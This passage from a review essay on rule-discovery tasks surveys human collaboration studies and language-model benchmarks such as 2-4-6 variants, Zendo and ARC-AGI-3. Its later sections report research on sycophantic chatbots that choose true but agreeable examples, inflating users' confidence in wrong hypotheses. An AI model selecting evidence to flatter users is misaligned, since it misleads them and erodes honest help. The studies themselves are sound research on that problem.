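Human pairs also gave a result that seems to contradict the simulation. In *Effective Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in Discovery and the Effects of Collaboration*, Tomita and Miwa (2002) found that working together on the 2-4-6 task helped only when both partners kept running positive tests and the rule was broad. Both used the same strategy, which was the wrong one for a broad rule. But the partners may have had different hypotheses, in which case their positive tests could refute each other's ideas, much as with DAX and MED.

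Partners can lose this advantage if one adopts the other's view. Hayashi and colleagues showed pairs of friends a series of patterns made of black and white shapes and asked them to find the rule for how many shapes appeared. The total number of black and white shapes went 6, 8, 10, 12 and then repeated. Partners sat at separate screens and could communicate only by talking. In 11 pairs, one partner's background made the black shapes stand out and the other's made the white ones stand out. Six of these pairs found the rule, compared with none of the six pairs in which the same colour stood out for both partners.

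In the successful pairs, each person typically kept counting the colour that stood out on their own screen, and the two compared their numbers. In the unsuccessful pairs, one person drifted towards counting the partner's colour. Having different viewpoints did not guarantee that people understood what their partner saw. Afterwards, eight of the 12 people in successful pairs could draw what their partner had seen, but only two of the ten in unsuccessful pairs could.

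### A prediction for AI partners

These results suggest that an AI partner should improve the discovery rate more if it asks people to justify their hypotheses and chooses different kinds of test from theirs than if it only adds suggestions. None of the studies tested an AI partner, however. Okada and Simon's pairs stated no more hypotheses than two people working separately, so extra ideas can't easily explain the pairs' higher scores. Requests for justification were among the clearest differences between pairs and single students. Miwa's simulation suggests that a partner who tests in the same way adds little.

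If talking helps only people who have run the crucial experiments, an AI partner that asks "what evidence supports that?" will do little for someone whose evidence fits every hypothesis. The partner should also get that person to run a more informative test. And it has to keep its own view, because if it drifts towards the user's hypothesis, as a sycophantic partner would, it stops offering the alternative that made it useful.

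The prediction is weakest where the person would never think of the right hypothesis. The human partners in these experiments were mostly fellow students with similar knowledge, so they often suggested ideas the other person could have had. An AI system may know of possibilities that the person doesn't. Laughlin and Futoran's groups adopted the correct hypothesis when somebody proposed it, and a person could likewise adopt one that an AI partner proposes. I therefore expect questions and different tests to matter most for rules like "increasing numbers", and suggestions to matter more for a rule like BigTrak's, where almost everyone starts with the wrong idea of what the number does.

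An experimenter could test this prediction by comparing four partners: an AI that only offers hypotheses, an AI that only suggests tests, an AI that only asks for evidence, and a fellow student. The prediction would be wrong if the partner that offers hypotheses helped most even with familiar rules.

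## How AI systems do on these tasks alone

Before pairing an AI system with people, an experimenter should measure how often the system discovers the rule on its own. If it nearly always succeeds, the experiment will test whether people accept correct answers rather than whether they search better with a partner. A system that succeeds half the time leaves more room for improvement, and people have to judge which of its suggestions to trust.

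The kinds of mistakes an AI system makes matter as well as its score. Miwa's simulated solvers did worst together when they tested in the same way, so an AI system that makes the same mistakes as people will probably be a poor partner for them.

### Number rules

*Failing to Falsify*, published in April 2026, gave language models a harder version of the 2-4-6 task. Each game starts with three whole numbers that fit four different rules, any of which can be the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Four sets of four rules, with five opening examples per set, gave 80 games. A model could use up to 45 turns, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of its guesses matched the hidden rule. This scoring is generous, because a model gets credit even for a correct rule that it guessed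 and then dropped.

The 11 "models" are eight distinct models, three of which are counted twice because they played both with and without writing out their reasoning first. The models also played under two instructions that psychologists had devised for people. One was to try the opposite of some property of the last triple, and the other was to look for two rules, DAX and MED.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Opposites | Two rules | Negative tests per positive test, ordinary instructions |
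|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 |
| *With written reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 |
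| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 |

Like Wason's students, every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Models that ran relatively more negative tests tended to find the rule more often, especially among those that reasoned in writing. But negative testing can't fully explain success, because when the three Qwen3 models began to reason in writing, their success rates rose while their ratios of negative to positive tests fell by more than half. Reasoning must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by leading them to better hypotheses or helping them make better use of the answers.

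The two instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but only among the models that reasoned in writing. The other models averaged 19% with ordinary instructions, 25% with opposites and 13% with two rules. The largest Qwen3 model fell from 33% to 10% when it had to state a second rule with no space to work it out. The reasoning models also wrote about 17% more text per turn with opposites and 38% more with two rules (excluding Gemini, whose text was not counted), so some of their gain may come from extra computation.

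To see whether the habit would last without the instruction, the researchers trained Qwen3 models to imitate tests chosen under the opposites instruction, but left the instruction out of the training examples. The trained models did better on new number rules and on the blicket detector, which was not part of their training, though telling an untrained model to think in opposites helped more on the detector. The smallest model also got better at correcting itself in mathematics. When told an answer was wrong and allowed to try again up to five times, it solved 60% of the problems in one competition set, compared with 33% before training. The largest model went from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. The mathematics experiment had no comparison model trained on ordinary sessions, so practice at any kind of repeated guessing might have had a similar effect.

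Newer models have replaced all eight. GPT-5, for instance, solved nearly every nexiom problem, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well a current AI partner would do.

### Hidden categories

Language models have very likely met the 2-4-6 task in their training data. In June 2026, Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing number rules with categories of things. A game might open with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate), when the rule is "animal". A player who suspects "vertebrate" and names three more vertebrates will always be told that they fit. Naming an ant, a crab and a snail would show that the rule is broader. Players had 20 turns to use on tests or guesses, and they learned whether each guess was right.

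GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, winning 75% of its 100 games. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and the best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. GPT-5-Nano, one of the smallest models, won only 12% despite having built-in reasoning. About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without built-in reasoning. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the odds of winning with only positive tests were about a sixtieth of the odds with none. This association is very strong, but the games are designed to favour negative testing.

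Two features of the benchmark make its scores hard to interpret. The 100 games have only five different answers (animal, artifact, body part, food and plant), so a player could win with little searching by trying a few very broad categories early. Each model also acted as the environment in its own games and sometimes answered its tests wrongly. A human checker agreed with 85% to 95% of the sampled answers from most models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on who won, but they checked only one test and one guess per game.

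In games they lost, models spent more of their turns on hypotheses that partly overlapped with the rule, as "things that live in forests" overlaps with "animals". They also proposed rules about spelling, such as "all the names start with *a*". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one spelling rule in 23 of the 25 games it lost. Lost games run to the full 20 turns, which gives a model more time to produce an odd idea, so the spelling rules may result from being stuck rather than cause it. Either way, the model is testing the wrong kind of rule, and a person could point this out in one sentence.

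### Zendo with pictures

*Playing ZendoWorld* (July 2026) turned Zendo into a benchmark. The structures are computer-drawn scenes of up to seven blocks, wedges and pyramids. As in the original game, a player has to predict correctly whether a scene follows the rule to earn a guess at the rule. After a wrong guess, the program picks a counterexample at random from the scenes for which the guessed rule gives the wrong answer. The game ends after 30 scenes. The 28 rules include "exactly one blue upright piece", "more red pieces than blue pieces" and "a pyramid touching an upright piece".

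Three kinds of AI agent played, each with four different models. The first asked the model what to do, the second kept a list of hypotheses weighted by probability, and the third turned the pictures into features and searched for a short program that sorted them correctly. They won between 8% and 36% of their games. Nineteen people played six of the games and won 73% on average, more than these agents won on the same six. A fourth agent, which had purpose-built vision and knew the formal language of the rules, won 92%, so 30 scenes are usually enough to work out the rule. The study did not include the strongest models of the time, and it ran the GPT models at low reasoning effort.

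Many of the failures happened because the AI systems misread the pictures. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, GPT-5.6 Terra's win rate rose from 34% to 59%, and that of the program-searching agent with the model Gemma 4 rose from 11% to 56%. A person could therefore help a great deal just by describing the scene, and an experimenter might mistake the improvement for better reasoning. Giving the AI written descriptions from the start would avoid this.

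Predicting labels well did not guarantee discovering the rule. The agent with weighted hypotheses predicted up to 81% of its labels correctly but never won more than 27% of its games. People predicted only 54% correctly but won far more often. The most informative scenes are the hardest to predict, so people may have predicted less accurately because they built scenes they were unsure about, though some may just have found prediction difficult.

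The agents often chose uninformative tests. A yes-or-no test gives the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. With written scenes and GPT-5.6 Terra, the three ordinary agents averaged less than 0.25 bits per test, the purpose-built agent averaged 0.54, and scenes drawn at random averaged 0.39. The ordinary agents did worse partly because they often repeated scenes they had already tried. These estimates depend on which rules the designers counted as possible, but a partner whose suggestions are less informative than random ones would waste a person's tests.

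### Missing what no hypothesis predicts

More recent models also did worse than random search in a numerical task. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol to find an equation linking an output to three inputs. One input had no effect. As another increased, the output rose and then levelled off. As the third increased, the output fell smoothly, except for a narrow peak that covered 7% of that input's range. The four starting measurements always missed the peak.

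In each of 12 rounds, a model proposed up to three equations and chose two new points to measure. It then saw which equations fitted best, on a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. A random choice of 24 points would hit the peak region at least once with probability 1 − 0.93^24, or 82%. Over 32 trials with the peak in different places, the models did much worse:

| Search method | Trials that measured inside the peak region | Trials that found the equation |
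|---|---|---|
| Always measuring the middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 | Fits no equations |
| Random points | 82% expected | Fits no equations |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The models were following the respectable advice to measure where the leading hypotheses disagree. Suppose that three smooth curves predict 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 at one end of the range, but 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52 in an unmeasured gap. If measurements are accurate to about 0.1, only one at the end can help to choose between the curves. But if the gap contains a peak that doubles the output, a measurement there will refute all three. Choosing measurements by where the hypotheses disagree misses this because it gives no weight to the possibility that they are all wrong. It is the best policy only when one of them is true.

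The penalty for extra parameters makes the trap worse. Until someone measures inside the peak, an equation with a peak fits no better than a smooth curve and has more parameters, so it ranks lower. The top-ranked smooth curves differ mainly near zero, where they are steepest. GPT-6.1-Sol took 70% of its measurements at two values, 0 and 2. By then its leading equations typically differed by less than the error in a single measurement, so it had almost nothing left to learn there.

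Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the disagreement less closely and spread its measurements more widely, but it favoured whole numbers. It reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between whole numbers. Cang ran 32 more trials with this model. Across all 64 trials, it reached the peak region in 32 and found the equation in only 11 of those. It succeeded in all ten trials where it measured at three or more places across the peak, and in one of the other 22. In some of those 22, it reached the peak too late for any follow-up measurements.

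Cang deliberately made the task misleading by leaving the peak out of the starting data. In a system without surprises, the same habit would do little harm. The random search also had an easier task, because it only had to land in the region, not explain what it found. Still, the result suggests that a human partner could help by asking which parts of the range nobody has measured. We don't know whether people would do this, because Cang didn't test any, and some students in Dunbar's genetics laboratory never tried an experiment without lactose.

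### Games without instructions

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, seem to point the other way. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. Like the prophet in Eleusis, the player shows that it knows the rules by using them and never has to state them.

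The score is higher when the player needs fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games, and the median number of actions among those who completed a level became the human baseline for that level. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Blind trial and error therefore scores badly even if it eventually completes the level.

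Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues report the first two figures, and ARC Prize reports the September ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the final 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in November.

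The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July how much these features helped GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup to compare models fairly. By September, memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapted one.

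Other systems kept an explicit record of what they had learned. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check it against everything that had happened so far, which brought Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to 99% on the public games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a smaller open-weight model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The model tested ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. People searching MilkTruck's on-screen record seldom got new ideas from it, so a partner that keeps and rechecks its own record of rules and hypotheses could be useful.

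These games are more forgiving in some respects than Cang's task, which may explain why models can master them and still miss a peak that random search would usually find. ARC Prize points out that the games' mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that their goals are closed-ended. Completing a level confirms that the player has understood enough of it. Cang's models worked with noisy measurements and had no feedback showing that their smooth curve was wrong. A player can also finish a game without discovering every feature of it, but an equation that left out the peak was wrong.

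Memory may also explain part of the difference. Cang sent each round as a separate prompt that included the measurements and the best equations but not the model's earlier reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by more than a third when it lost its earlier reasoning. Rerunning Cang's trials with continuous memory would show whether the models then notice the gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score in the adapted setup, so a human partner could not improve its score. To study partnership on ARC-AGI-3, an experimenter would have to use a weaker system or restrict what the AI may do.

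### Laboratories where agents still fail

Researchers have also built simulated laboratories for AI agents, which leave more room for improvement. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent studies crystals whose properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another through hidden equations. It sees some earlier measurements, changes properties of one crystal to see the effects, and then has to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. It also has to state which properties affect which.

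Good predictions often came with a wrong explanation. In a system with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly when it received only measurements, but its account of the causal links scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means naming every link and adding no false ones. When it could also run experiments, the account improved to 0.80 but correct predictions fell to 80%, so scoring predictions alone would have favored the condition with the less accurate account.

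Agents also stopped too soon. In the smaller systems, both successful and failed runs used only about half of the permitted experiments. Failed runs tended to end with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data, much as the BigTrak children kept rules that earlier results had disproved. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its final hypothesis against its data before answering. A human partner could ask for the same check without knowing anything about crystals. In systems with four variables, the check raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60%.

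*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can choose from about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. To pass, the agent has to explain the cause of the drop and recover at least 90% of the improvement that the best repair would bring.

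GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Their experiments show that they failed at different stages. In its first set of runs, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of the systems but found a working repair in only half. When it found none, it usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, testing a relevant control on its own in only 59% of the systems. Agents that tried a working repair nearly always recommended it. Advice on which control to try might therefore help someone working with Claude Opus 5.5 but do little for someone working with GPT-6 Astra.

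A simple script repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra (53%), though it explained the causes poorly. It ranked the controls by how closely they tracked the output in one batch of measurements, then tested them in turn. Experimenters who find that people do better with an AI partner should therefore also test how much a script like this helps. If it helps just as much, people may have needed only an orderly list of things to test.

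Memory mattered here too. In the standard version, the agent sees only its last result and its own notes on each turn. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra passed in 56% of the systems, up from 41% in its first run, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Chen and colleagues used 54 systems, and results can vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three runs. Experimenters should therefore measure a partner's solo performance more than once.

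No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent faults each caused part of the lost output. Agents rarely recommended repairs for both faults. A person could help here by noticing that a repair had recovered only part of the lost output and asking what caused the remaining loss.

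## When the AI supplies the evidence

In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths used a mathematical argument and a modified 2-4-6 task to examine how an AI partner can mislead people with genuine examples. They treat sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence. Unlike a chatbot that invents facts, a sycophantic one may give only true examples but choose those that suit what the user already thinks.

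### Why agreeable examples teach nothing on average

The argument concerns a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The user gives each hypothesis h a prior probability p(h) and tells the AI one of them, h\*. An honest source would then produce an example d from the real process. The AI instead draws d from p(d|h\*), which describes the examples we would expect if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this, takes d as independent evidence about the world, and updates to

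p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d).

Here p(d) is how likely the user thought the example was, averaged over all the hypotheses. Now suppose that many users share these beliefs and name each hypothesis as often as they believe it. Across all of them, the AI produces d with probability Σ p(d|h\*) p(h\*), summed over h\*, which is exactly p(d). The average belief in any hypothesis h after the example is therefore

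Σ p(d) p(h|d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h),

summed over d, because the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1. As a group, the users end where they began. The true rule appears nowhere in the calculation, so it can't pull anyone's beliefs towards it.

For someone who has already named h\*, however, the expected belief in h\* after the example is p(h\*) multiplied by Σ p(d|h\*)²/p(d). That sum equals 1 if h\* gives every example the same probability as the user's overall beliefs do, and is greater than 1 otherwise. So, on average, each user becomes surer of whichever hypothesis they named.

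Suppose only two rules are possible, "even numbers rising by two" (the narrow rule) and "any even numbers" (the broad rule), and the broad one is true. Each of 100 users gives the narrow rule a probability of 80%, so 80 of them name it and 20 name the broad rule. The AI shows each user one example drawn from the rule they named. The narrow rule always produces a triple that rises by two, and we assume the broad rule does so one time in ten.

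| Rule the user named | Example the AI shows | Users | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Rises by two | 80 | 97.6% |
| Broad | Rises by two | 2 | 97.6% |
| Broad | Does not rise by two | 18 | 0% |

The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, but the 80 people who named it are now almost certain that this false rule is correct. If the AI had drawn its examples from the true rule, 90 of the 100 users would have seen a triple that ruled out the narrow one, and average belief in it would have fallen to about 10%.

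The jump from 80% to 97.6% depends on where the user thinks the example came from. If the user had proposed 8, 10, 12 and a program had confirmed that it fit, belief in the narrow rule would have stayed at 80%, since both rules predict that answer. The triple supports the narrow rule only if the user assumes it was drawn at random from all the triples that fit, because such a draw would seldom rise by two if the rule allowed any even numbers.

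People do pay attention to how evidence was selected. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an explorer who wants to know which animals on an island have a certain enzyme in their blood. If the explorer examined only birds and found the enzyme in most of them, we learn little about other animals. If the explorer started with animals known to have the enzyme and they all turned out to be birds, other animals probably lack it. In the paper's experiments, people extended the property to fewer animals in the second kind of case, even when they learned how the sample was selected only after seeing it. They could also drop a false account of the selection and reason from the corrected one. Telling users that an AI picked its examples to match their guess might therefore undo some of their false confidence, although none of these experiments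 involved a chatbot.

### Choosing among true facts

The derivation lets the AI draw examples from the user's guess even if they don't occur in reality. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that can report only true facts. The user starts with even odds on a true claim. In each round, the user states a view, choosing each side with probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot sees two facts, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports a fact that supports the user's stated view if either does.

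When the user states the false view, a sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it does so 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds on the false view by 1.5, and each contrary fact divides them by 1.5. If b is the user's current belief in the false view, a chatbot that is sycophantic in every round supports that view with probability 0.16 + 0.48b. When b is above about 71%, this probability exceeds one half, so the chatbot's facts, though true, are more likely to move the user away from the truth than towards it.

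Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This happened significantly more often with a truthful chatbot that was sycophantic in only one round out of ten than with an impartial one. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to estimate how much, became sure of the false view far less often, but some still did. These users did worse with a truthful sycophantic chatbot than with one that made things up, probably because selecting facts leaves fewer signs that something is wrong.

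The simulated users could go wrong over up to 100 rounds and had no other source of information. People who can run their own tests have a way to correct their mistakes, but neither this model nor the one by Batista and Griffiths includes such tests.

### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the sequence 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule, estimated how likely they were to be right, and received more sequences that fit the real rule. GPT-5.1-Chat took part, with instructions that varied by group. The table shows the change in confidence from the first round to the third for four of the five groups.

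| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chatbot told to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chatbot told to confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chatbot with its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group the chatbot had instructions to be agreeable, and 11.8% found the rule.

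People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. With about 110 people in each group, the difference of 23.6 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. It makes sense because most people take the order or spacing of 2, 4, 6 to be part of the rule. Only 10 of the 125 all-even triples from 1 to 10 increase, so almost any random example would contradict such a guess. Even with this help, seven out of ten people failed to find the rule. Many seem to have learned that their guess was wrong without working out the actual rule.

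The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. In an exploratory test, Batista and Griffiths concluded that the two were equivalent because the difference in discovery rates was reliably smaller than 11.9 percentage points. But that limit is generous for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%, since one group could have done twice as well as the other and the two would still have counted as equivalent. The similarity in confidence is more informative because ratings differed widely between the other groups.

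### How much of the difference is due to sycophancy?

The fairest comparison is between the chatbot told to confirm and the chatbot told to contradict, because both used the same model and chose examples with access to the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths planned this comparison before the experiment. The effect on confidence was large, at about 30 points. The effect on discovery was not statistically significant (p = .143), with roughly nine people discovering the rule in one group and 16 in the other. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that agreeable examples raise confidence, but much weaker evidence that they prevent discovery.

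One possible reason is that an example that contradicts one guess can still fit another wrong guess. If a user guesses "even numbers rising by two", a chatbot could offer 2, 4, 8, which contradicts that guess but still fits "even numbers in order of size". A random sequence such as 10, 2, 8 contradicts both. If so, people in the random group did better because their examples were more varied, and a partner could offer the same variety without information about what the user believes.

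The random sequences also suited this particular rule. They were all known to fit it, and by Klayman and Ha's analysis such cases are very good at exposing a guess that is too narrow. But they cannot expose a guess that is too broad. If the rule had been "even numbers rising by two" and someone had guessed "any even numbers", every random example of the rule would also have fit the guess. A researcher could get such examples from, for example, a register of confirmed cases of a disease, but often no such register exists.

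Everyone in the experiment received examples from the experimenters' system, so we can't tell whether the default chatbot made people worse at finding the rule or simply failed to help them. The chatbot did no harm if people working alone with their own tests would have succeeded 6% of the time, but it did a lot of harm if they would have succeeded 30% of the time. Results from Wason's students don't settle this, because those students had a different rule, more time and feedback on their announcements.

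Participants also couldn't choose their own tests, as Wason's students could. They could only wait for the next example, and every example fit the rule. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) argue that choosing one's own observations can make learning easier because only the learner's own choices depend on the learner's current hypothesis. *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* replicated the advantage they found for active learners. The nexiom experiment found a similar gap between people who chose tests and people who watched them.

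This seems to conflict with Batista and Griffiths, who criticize a source of evidence for depending on the user's hypothesis. But a learner who chooses an observation doesn't yet know the answer, which may be no. When a chatbot picks an example that fits both the guess and the rule, the answer is already settled. Evidence that depends on a hypothesis can be very useful, provided that it could have contradicted it.

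Between 1.8% and 16.1% of each group also gave no confidence rating. These missing ratings could matter for the small increases. If a group whose recorded ratings rose by 5.4 points were missing 16% of its ratings, an average fall of 28 points among the people who gave none would cancel the rise. Missing ratings could not plausibly explain the 62-point gap between the default chatbot and the random sequences.

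The most serious problem for studying research partners is that the chatbot knew the rule. It served as the environment, because people learned about the rule only through its examples, and also as a partner, because it responded to their guesses. No partner in real research both knows the answer and chooses which evidence a colleague can see.

The AI's knowledge of the rule also changes what the user should infer from its examples. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that people generalise more readily from varied examples than from similar ones when they believe that someone helpful selected them. A helpful teacher who knows the rule would normally answer a wrong guess with a counterexample, so a sensible listener who receives another example that fits will conclude that the guess is probably right.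 The participants' growing confidence may therefore have been a reasonable response to an informant who appeared to be helping. The same example might have persuaded them less if it had come from a partner who did not know the rule either.

Even if these objections are right, choosing examples to fit a user's guess can raise the user's confidence without bringing the user any closer to the rule. A chatbot with no special instructions did this, so the problem doesn't require a badly designed or deliberately flattering system. It is still unknown how often this would happen when people can run their own tests.

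### Studies of advice and opinions

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly or repeated it with a newer model. The closest thing to a reply is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which has the control group that Batista and Griffiths lacked. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how likely it was that a marble came from a particular bag. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

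The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's initial leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat, although taking the advice at face value should have moved them further apart. They also became more accurate on the tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the gap was about the same as without a chat. So sycophancy pushed people apart, but not by enough to outweigh the useful content of the advice.

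Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose one user thinks the answer is 60 and another thinks 40, and the AI shifts its own estimate towards each user's side. If both users anticipate the shift correctly and give the corrected advice half the weight, the gap between them falls from 20 to 10. If the AI shifts its advice by 5 more than they expect, the gap falls only to 15, and if it shifts by 10 more, the gap stays at 20. The gap widens only when the shift exceeds what they expect by more than 10. Consistent with the model, people who used AI tools at least weekly moved closer together than people who used them less.

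This kind of correction works because the advice still contains the AI's own estimate, which users can recover by subtracting the flattery. It would help less when the AI chooses examples to fit the user's guess. A user who realises that the chatbot would have offered 8, 10, 12 under either rule will rightly ignore the example and avoid false confidence, but will be no closer to the rule because they still lack the evidence that the chatbot left out.

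The two studies also differ in what the AI could provide. In the conversations, more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and the chatbot could state facts or help with a calculation. A single sequence of numbers that fits the user's guess provides none of this. The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that sycophancy is most harmful when the user depends on the AI for evidence.

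In studies of opinions, agreeable chatbots affect people's confidence more clearly than their conclusions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to a version told to put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. These questions have no agreed answer, so we can't say whether the loss of confidence was an improvement. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying, so we should be wary of judging an AI partner by how much its users like it.

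Cheng (2025) reports that sycophantic replies about personal disputes made people more confident that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the study compared these replies with those of an AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show what people would have thought without an AI.

Newer models are probably still sycophantic in much the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more support than opposition on average, and there was no significant trend since 2024. That doesn't show how these models would choose number sequences, but anyone could test this without recruiting participants by giving a model the rule "all even" and a user's guess, asking it for examples, and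 counting how many fit the guess. If the guess were "even numbers rising by two", only three of the 125 all-even triples from 1 to 10 would fit, so a strong preference for them would be obvious after a few dozen requests.

### Separating the partner from the environment

An experimenter would have to use a program, instead of the chatbot, to check people's tests against the hidden rule in order to find out how a sycophantic partner affects discovery. This is easy to do for number rules. *Failing to Falsify* describes an earlier benchmark for language models in which the hidden rule is a formula that is either true or false of any three numbers, and the solver can submit up to 30 triples before guessing. A program that applies such a formula doesn't make the occasional mistakes that Bertolazzi and colleagues found when language models answered the tests, and it can't adjust its answers to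 please anyone.

The AI partner would know only what the person knows. It could suggest triples, but the person would decide which ones to submit, and the program would answer yes or no. A sycophantic suggestion could then disprove the guess it was meant to support, since a triple that fits the guess may still break the rule. The experiment would need both broad and narrow rules, because using only broad rules would exaggerate the harm an agreeable partner does, while using only narrow ones might make such a partner look helpful.

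In real research, an AI can also supply evidence by finding what already exists, such as relevant papers or past measurements that a scientist asks for. To imitate this, the program could generate 200 triples and mark each one as fitting the rule or not. The partner would see the whole collection but not the rule, and would pass on a few triples at a time. Some people would get triples the partner chose, and others would get the same number chosen at random from the same collection. Any difference between the groups would then come from the selection. A third group could browse the collection themselves, which would show whether people choose any better than a sycophantic partner does.

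Both versions would need a group that works without an AI partner, and enough people in each group to detect a difference of a few points when discovery rates are this low. Participants should have to rate their confidence before going on to the next round, so that ratings don't go missing more often in some groups than in others. It would also help to ask separately how confident they are in their first guess and in their current one. Otherwise, someone who dropped a wrong guess and is now rightly confident in a better one would look much the same as someone who kept their first guess.

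The experimenter could also tell half the participants how the partner chooses its examples. If the argument about scepticism is right, this warning should lower people's confidence in wrong guesses. It should raise the discovery rate only slightly among people who see only the partner's examples, and more among those who can run their own tests.

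## When the AI suggests hypotheses, tests or answers

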